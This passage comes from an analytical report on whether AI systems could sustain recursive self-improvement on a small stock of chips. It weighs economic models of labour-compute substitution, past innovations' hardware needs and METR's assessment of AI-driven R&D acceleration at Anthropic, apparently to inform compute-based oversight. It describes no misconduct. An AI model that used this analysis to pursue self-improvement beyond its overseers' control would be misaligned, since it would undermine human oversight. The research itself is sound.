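| 3.5-fold | All methods, lower estimate | 13% |
| 10-fold | All methods, higher estimate | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, because laboratories now spend much more on AI researchers. That would reduce the return to research and raise the threshold again. Little is published about research spending, so the true return could be higher or lower. The top row is the most worrying for a small site, because if algorithms for small training runs really improve by only half each year, AI would have to help much more before the loop could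 sustain itself there.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the loop to get stronger. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, both of which were too weak to be much use. Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 did about as well as human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, and by April 2026 its newer Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of coding agents in research suggests it finds them increasingly valuable. The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points could have added much more than the early ones, so an average below the threshold is weak evidence that the loop is below it now.

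The loop could also exceed the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI will improve some parts of training more easily than others. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The run still needs just over half as much compute as before, and improving the same process further would save almost nothing. Other improvements have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

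Cunningham and colleagues describe laboratories where people still do much of the work, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from complete automation. Both estimates can be right, and progress might not start accelerating until AI had taken over most of the remaining tasks.

### What fewer chips would change

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived a similar threshold independently. His model is useful here because it separates how fast research goes from whether it amplifies itself. The quantity that matters is a reproduction number:

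R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and the other work needed to build the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next.

Compute, money and staff do not appear in the formula. In the simplest version of the model, they speed up progress but do not affect whether it is self-amplifying. A huge laboratory could make rapid progress with R below one, while a tiny one with R above one could make barely noticeable progress.

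This gives some support to the idea of self-improvement on few chips, but two other parts of the model count against it. Burtsev notes that a shortage of capacity for experiments can reduce χ, which might put a small site below the threshold. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a gain can grow. If R is 2, a gain can at best double once per cycle, however productive the researchers are. In the earlier example, one large training run on 1,000 chips would take 40 years. A small site could shorten its cycle by training smaller models or by improving an existing one, but it would then depend on those methods producing a better researcher.

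Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can be self-amplifying as a group even if none is on its own, because each benefits from the others' improvements. A small project that reads published papers and uses other people's models is part of that larger loop, so it could progress even if its own loop were quite weak. However, it would depend on what others chose to release.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss how badly a shortage of chips could hurt if the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale, as it did for the Transformer. In an extreme case they describe, each algorithm needs a certain amount of training compute before it helps at all, and capability is:

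C = min(A, T) × T

Once algorithmic efficiency (A) exceeds training compute (T), better algorithms don't increase capability, which stays at T² until someone gets more chips. An automated laboratory could then keep discovering better algorithms without being able to use them.

They do not think this extreme case describes the real world, and they suggest why past progress may make small sites look worse than they are. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than at small scale. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have different priorities and might find algorithms that make much better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

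### How much hardware past discoveries needed

Past innovations are better evidence than models on this point. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in the main phase of training that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The original Transformer's experiments, for instance, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, all much slower than H100s.

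Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them. He concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of better algorithms very much.

The estimate of "about half" is somewhat uncertain because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a figure for hardware. Of these 23, 13 are below the cap. Most of the innovations without a figure used a lot of compute. Six of them used more than 10^23 FLOP each. Eight H100s could have done that work, but each innovation would have kept them busy for between one and four years at the speed assumed in the earlier example.

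On the other hand, eight of the ten innovations at or above the cap are methods for spreading a training run over many chips. One of them, ZeRO, took hardly any operations to develop but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, because a method for coordinating a large cluster has to be tested on one. A developer with eight chips would not need most of these methods, so the cap excludes fewer useful discoveries than it first appears to, at least if the developer never intends to train a large model.

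The trend is less favourable to small sites. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute needed for each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. All 13 innovations known to fit under the cap date from 2023 or earlier. The eight from 2024 each took at least 69 times as many operations as the original Transformer. If these trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, more than the threshold in the new American export rule but a small fraction of what a leading laboratory has.

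Barnett's figures cover only the experiments in published papers. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work each innovation built on, much of the later large-scale testing, and discoveries that companies kept to themselves. But he points out that the researchers mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, so some could probably have managed with less.

Meta or DeepSeek used each of the 36 innovations in a large model, so all of them worked at that scale. But this is partly because Barnett chose innovations that were already known to work. Meta and DeepSeek had the hardware to test which ideas still worked at large scale, and a researcher with eight chips would not. The discoveries also came from human researchers, so they are evidence about how much equipment good ideas need, but little evidence about whether an AI system could keep producing them.

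### AI researchers on small models

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested AI agents on that second question. Cunningham and colleagues report that it asked agents to speed up NanoGPT, a small language-model training program that volunteers compete to make faster. METR compared the gains that agents and people achieved for a given amount of money. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' costs included running the agents and the chips for their experiments.

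The agents improved their results at first, but levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars, which would rent a single chip for a month or two. People kept finding improvements as they spent more. Cunningham and a co-author compare this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes all the fruit within reach and then gains very little from more searching.

If this pattern is general, running more copies of the same agent would not sustain a loop on any number of chips. A better agent could find harder improvements, but making NanoGPT train faster did not improve the agent in METR's test, because the models NanoGPT trains are far too weak to do research. The result also comes from a single run on one program that volunteers had long worked on, so agents might find more in newer or less studied areas.

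The same objection applies to the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues do not cite a source for the number. People made the improvements, often with hardware and ideas from much larger projects. Some of the methods are also used in today's largest models, but the 700-fold figure does not measure how much they save there.

A small site can sustain recursive self-improvement only if it has enough compute to retrain a model that is good enough at AI research to find changes that make its successor better. Such a site could easily retrain GPT-2, but GPT-2 can't do that research.

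## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce experiments

A small site with very capable AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but few chips to test them on. Whether it could keep up depends on how far research labour can replace experimental compute, and the two views described so far disagree about this. Economists know how to measure this kind of substitution, at least in industries with better data.

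### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one easily makes up for a shortage of the other, as machinery can for farm workers. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, like a car and its fuel. Many pairs fall in between. A hundred astronomers sharing one telescope will get more out of it than two would, but not fifty times as much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

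F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is effective research effort.
- K is experimental compute.
- L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, which leaves 1−γ for labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

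Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, so a simpler one replaces it: F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so F is 1. Its research labour then grows tenfold while its compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent on each input is −1, and F becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour could not raise F above 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, F is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

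The differences are much larger for a group that has only 1% of the laboratory's experimental compute.

| σ | Effort with tenfold labour and unchanged compute | Labour needed to match the laboratory with 1% of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | No amount is enough; the group never exceeds 2% of the laboratory's effort |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 times the laboratory's |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 times the laboratory's |

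At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, better researchers would be nearly useless to the group until it got more chips. At 1, they could make up for the shortage, but only in very large numbers. At 2, the group would hardly need chips for experiments. The formula even implies that four times the labour could match the laboratory with no experiments at all, which is a good reason not to trust the formula at the extremes.

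AI researchers also run on chips. If the group also had only 1% of the laboratory's inference compute, each of its chips would have to produce about 360 times as much research labour as each of the laboratory's when σ is 2, and 10,000 times as much when σ is 1. A group with few chips therefore needs AI researchers that are far better than the laboratory's or use far less compute.

### What σ implies for acceleration

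Whitfill and Wu put research effort into an equation for progress:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

This matches Davidson and Houlden's equation for software progress, in different notation. A is the quality of algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, θ is a constant, and φ replaces 1−β, so it is higher when new ideas are easier to find. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed, so better algorithms provide more research labour but no more experimental compute.

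| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if new ideas get easier to find fast enough on their own. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused explosive growth, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

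Davidson and Houlden's estimates assume that σ is exactly 1. This avoids a ceiling, but the weight on compute, γ, still matters a lot. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of a leading laboratory's research money goes on compute rather than researchers. In a competitive market, that share would equal γ. With compute fixed, the returns to software research would then fall to a third, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden cut their figure by only a quarter for the same reason. The larger cut assumes a competitive market, which is doubtful when one company, Nvidia, sells so many of the chips.

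### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four developers responded as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list come to 25. If the companies minimised their costs, then:

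ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. Compute got much cheaper relative to staff over the period. If the companies increased their compute per employee by a larger percentage than the relative price changed, σ is above 1.

In this version, which counts raw compute, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Research labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a small site's shortage of chips might not matter much.

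The other version assumes that a useful experiment has to be some fraction of the size of the largest training run. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × K/T

T is training compute, and x measures how much a company can learn from small tests. If a test a thousandth of the size of the final run is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

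The answers differ because the two versions use different prices for compute. One uses the price of an hour on a chip, which fell relative to wages. If labour and compute were complements, the companies should then have spent a growing share of their money on staff, and they did not. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew faster than the cost of each operation fell. The companies' spending shifted towards experiments as they became more expensive, as expected if the inputs are complements. The result therefore depends largely on whether the size of a useful experiment grows with the size of frontier training runs. The value of x doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant, but if x rose as fast as training runs grew, there would be no reason to use the near-frontier version.

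Whitfill and Wu also tried several changes to the data and the method.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu added the re-estimate in the last row after comments on an earlier version they had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Better algorithms let the same chip do more useful experiments, so the price of a given kind of experiment may have fallen faster than the chip's rental price. The adjustment assumes a steady rate of improvement because nobody has good yearly data. Whitfill and Wu call all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. With a standard error of 0.10,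 it is also compatible with exactly 1. The practical difference is small at first. With equal weights, tenfold labour produces about 2.9 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.89, compared with 3.2 times at an elasticity of 1. At 0.89, more labour alone can raise effort at most roughly 300-fold.

All these figures rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research spending that year, which suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not change the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the near-frontier version, because it means that the number of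 experiments never changes in the data. That version explains 98% of the variation, a suspiciously close fit given that training compute is on both sides of its equation. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to its equation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct. This is a reason to take the near-frontier version seriously despite its problems, but not to treat its result of zero as a measurement.

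More recent work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that it is unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the conditions under which AI can replace human researchers, and leaves the other roles of compute to future research.

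### How high a ceiling might be

In a post for Forethought, Davidson responds to economists who borrowed an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that figure would cap software progress on the same chips at about six times today's speed. He thinks a cap below ten times is implausible because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could do so much to improve experiments. He prefers a range of about 0.83 to 1 for σ.

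The table converts his figures and adds the limit for a site with a thousandth of a large developer's compute. That limit is a thousandth of the developer's, because it is proportional to compute in the formula.

| σ | Fastest possible progress at a large developer, compared with its pace today | Fastest possible progress at the small site, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.2% |
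| 0.67 | 4 times | 0.4% |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 3% |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | about 100% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson is mainly concerned with large developers, which could accelerate dramatically at any value in his range. He finds that the choice between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference to them until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The choice matters to the small site from the start, because at 0.83 it could never progress at more than 3% of the large developer's present pace, however good its researchers became.

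Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers getting cleverer or thinking faster. These are good reasons to doubt that the figure for AI research is 0.7, but they are weaker evidence that it is close to 1. Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

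### Smaller experiments

Davidson suggests that researchers could learn from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

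Nobody knows whether software progress slowed. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate to work with, and they consider the evidence that the rate has been constant quite weak. The number of researchers also grew over the same years, which could have hidden part of any slowdown.

Evidence about particular algorithms is mixed. Barnett found that many innovations in leading models came from papers whose experiments needed very little hardware, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research from the University of Chicago's XLab that is closer to Gundlach and colleagues' result. He writes that the improvements that help capabilities most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

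A small site could avoid the problem by keeping its own models small. If it trains models a thousandth the size of a laboratory's and has a thousandth of the experimental compute, it can run just as many tests near its own frontier. It would learn a lot about small models, but those models, like GPT-2, might be too weak to do the research themselves.

### Better choice of experiments

A good researcher can get more from each test by choosing it well, stopping it early if it is going badly, and drawing the right conclusion from the result. This reply now has more direct evidence than Davidson's others.

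*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from the ability to write code. It gave AI models and 24 human experts research problems such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Both could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI system wrote everyone's code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time and five days in total. The study measured how much chip time a model needed to match the best human result on each of the eight tasks.

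The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as one of theirs. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

This is good evidence that better judgement can save compute, but a multiplier of 2.3 is far too small to make up for a thousandfold shortage. At the recent rate of doubling, a model would reach a multiplier of 1,000 in a little over two years. On these tasks, that would mean matching 40 hours of an expert's experiments in under two and a half minutes of chip time. A large developer could use the same model, so the site would have to improve just to avoid falling further behind.

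The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace did not increase. The models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result efficiently, but they are improving more slowly at surpassing it. Self-improvement needs results that go beyond what people have already found.

Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that their multiplier applies to time. Doubling efficiency means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which is not the same as finishing in the original time with half the chips. They chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and with only one chip they could not test whether a discovery still works in a large model.

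Choosing experiments well also takes compute. The test did not count the operations that the models used for reasoning. *PrimeScientist* (2026) does count this use in a comparison of two automated research systems, each with a budget of one million tokens (fragments of text) for each of six tasks. The system that planned its research more carefully got comparable or better results from 112 attempts, while the other made 158. But one of its planning components used 21% to 37% of the tokens in a run. A site short of chips would save compute on experiments but use part of the saving for inference.

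### More efficient code

Davidson also replies that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is scarce. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability with the same compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past.

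In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms increase only labour. If they also increase useful experiments at the same rate, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, and the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1. This assumption, which lowered their estimate of σ to 0.89, would therefore also make a value below 1 much less of an obstacle.

The reply holds only while the laboratory experiments on models of the same capability. If it uses its better algorithms to train more capable models, it has to experiment on more capable models too. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain then cancels out, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the final training run equally. A laboratory could alternate, first greatly reducing the compute needed to run and test its existing models, then using the larger AI workforce this allows to attempt a better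 model. The second step might still require more chips than a small site has.

Experiments might also get cheaper more slowly than AI researchers do, in which case they would become the bottleneck again.

### Tests and disclosures that would help

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Using AI agents as the researchers would make such trials cheaper, and some of the software already exists. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that gives a research agent a budget and deducts from it when the agent generates data, trains models or evaluates them. The experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

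To estimate σ, a trial would have to vary the number or quality of the agents as well as the compute budget, for example by giving some sites ten times as many agents as others at each level of compute. The extra agents should bring the largest percentage gain where compute is plentiful if labour and compute are complements, and where compute is scarce if they are substitutes.

The winning methods would then need testing in much larger models to see whether they still work. Ho and Whitfill concede that only a few organisations could afford to do this at the frontier.

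AI laboratories could publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Their own calibration put today's feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Yearly figures for experiments would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the share for experiments stays at one third.

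An even more useful disclosure would be the size of the smallest trial that correctly predicted each improvement in a laboratory's latest model. If those trials have stayed the same size while final training runs grew a hundredfold, a small site could find many of the same improvements. If the trials have grown in proportion, the site would fall further behind with each generation of models.

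## What has been measured inside the laboratories

Outsiders usually have to judge a laboratory's pace from the models it releases. In 2026 Anthropic also let METR, the group behind the NanoGPT test, study its internal records. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether any shortage would soon slow progress.

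*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements at different stages of training, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

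Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can check only part of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

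### What METR found

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Question | METR's answer | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are test scores rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The tests favour tasks that are easy to check |
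| How much faster are models improving at well-specified tasks? | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | This is a judgement, based partly on redacted evidence |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from using AI? | About 80% | METR calls the number very uncertain |
| Did training compute start to grow faster? | No, and METR is confident of this | Training is only one use of compute |
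| Will a shortage stop further progress within 12 months? | METR saw no evidence of one | Its view of the possible shortages changed several times |

The test scores could also exaggerate the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like a speed-up. However, the scores could understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

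A one-off jump can look like acceleration. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. One unusually good model could explain that pattern without the research process having sped up. The unreleased models make this explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The evidence for a lasting change therefore depends a good deal on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

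METR is less sure about the causes than about the speed-up. It thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's reasons for the second claim are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

METR also found no laboratory that operates without people. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be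 able to in the near future.

These results are good evidence of a feedback loop, since Anthropic's models help to make better models. They do not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to speed up without growth in outside inputs. METR found that the growth of training compute did not speed up, but compute could still have grown a great deal. The pace of progress could also double and then stop rising.

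METR has some independence from Anthropic, the company it assessed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic in its reviews of the company's risk reports.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

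AI would have to make individual researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of the whole laboratory. Separate figures for these individual speedups therefore offer a rough check on METR's estimate.

The most dramatic figures come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Counts of code are more objective, but they measure volume rather than productivity. Anthropic says that its engineers each produced 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and that this almost certainly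 overstates the gain in productivity.

The meaning of such a multiple is not always clear. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On his definition, AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical employees do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. When he wrote the post, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

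Cotra estimates the gain implied by METR's result. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that each contributed half of past growth, and that training compute kept growing at its old rate. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

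Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain, so multiplying algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses a factor of about 10, and notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported.

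The agreement is interesting, but it could be accidental, since the model is rough and the poll is weak. METR (2026) used a lower figure in a July research note, guessing that Anthropic's overall research would double in speed once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, perhaps in the next year or so. All of these calculations assume that AI adds labour without changing the amount of experimental compute.

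### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) challenges that assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses compute to test ideas. If AI lets researchers write many more tests, extra chips to run them become more valuable, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide the chips.

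Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If AI doubles the amount of work that researchers get done and compute stays the same, the laboratory's rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute, the rate rises by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so progress is exactly twice as fast overall.

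| Change in the laboratory | Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles labour | 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| The laboratory doubles its compute | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI alone doubles progress | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |

Progress can double because AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive, or because much weaker AI is combined with twice the research compute. Observing the doubling alone is not enough to tell which happened.

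When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%, based on their exponents. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This reduces AI's own share to 44% and attributes 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still unexplained.

He bases the growth in research compute on Anthropic's incentives, not on its records, and this is the weakest part of the argument. METR may have seen figures that settle the matter and been unable to publish them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists the objections that Tadepalli considers:

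- Extra compute may get more expensive as Anthropic uses more, because it has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of the next chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.
- Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research. For AI to deserve 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that watches its compute so closely.
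- Labour may matter far more than the formula assumes. A split of about 90 to 10 would rescue METR's figure, but laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that compute matters at least as much.

The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. If the two are complements instead, Tadepalli finds that AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost of compute rises fourfold with each doubling. One researcher METR interviewed said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer by coding. This is only one person's impression, but it fits complements better than substitutes.

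For compute to grow in step with AI's help, Anthropic must also be able to raise more money and think the extra progress is worth the cost. Under the same formula, a company with a fixed research budget would spend the same amount on compute however productive its researchers became. Anthropic's recent contracts make a growing budget plausible, but they do not show how much of the new capacity went to experiments.

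The two sides disagree partly about how to assign credit. If AI made the extra experiments worth running, one could reasonably credit it with the whole gain. But for a site that cannot get more chips, only the gain that AI would have produced without those chips is relevant. If AI alone accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain in a rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without extra research compute would have been about 1.7 times the old one, and if it accounts for 44%, about 1.4 times. Both figures assume that compute kept growing at its earlier rate.

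The 80% and 44% figures also don't separate the benefit of better models from the benefit of running many more copies of them. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A site with the same model but few chips would get little of the benefit of running many copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much compute to their own use of AI as ordinary users have. The estimate is rough, but if the difference is anywhere near that large, having a model is a poor guide to how much research it can do.

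Tadepalli sees his result as support for rules that restrict research compute. It at least gives reason to doubt that METR's finding supports the view that software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

### The laboratories' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a direct measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

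Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

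The index also counts work rather than progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and contribute much less than a quarter of the important ideas if people keep the hardest problems for themselves. The faster pace that METR measured began around October 2025, when Claude was leading almost no work, so AI can have contributed to the initial increase only as an assistant. The later growth in AI-led work cannot explain that increase, though it might explain why the pace has stayed high.

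Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven AI research. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have some way of measuring the compute used for AI-driven research separately. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of this quantity, but a regulator could evidently ask for it, at least from Anthropic.

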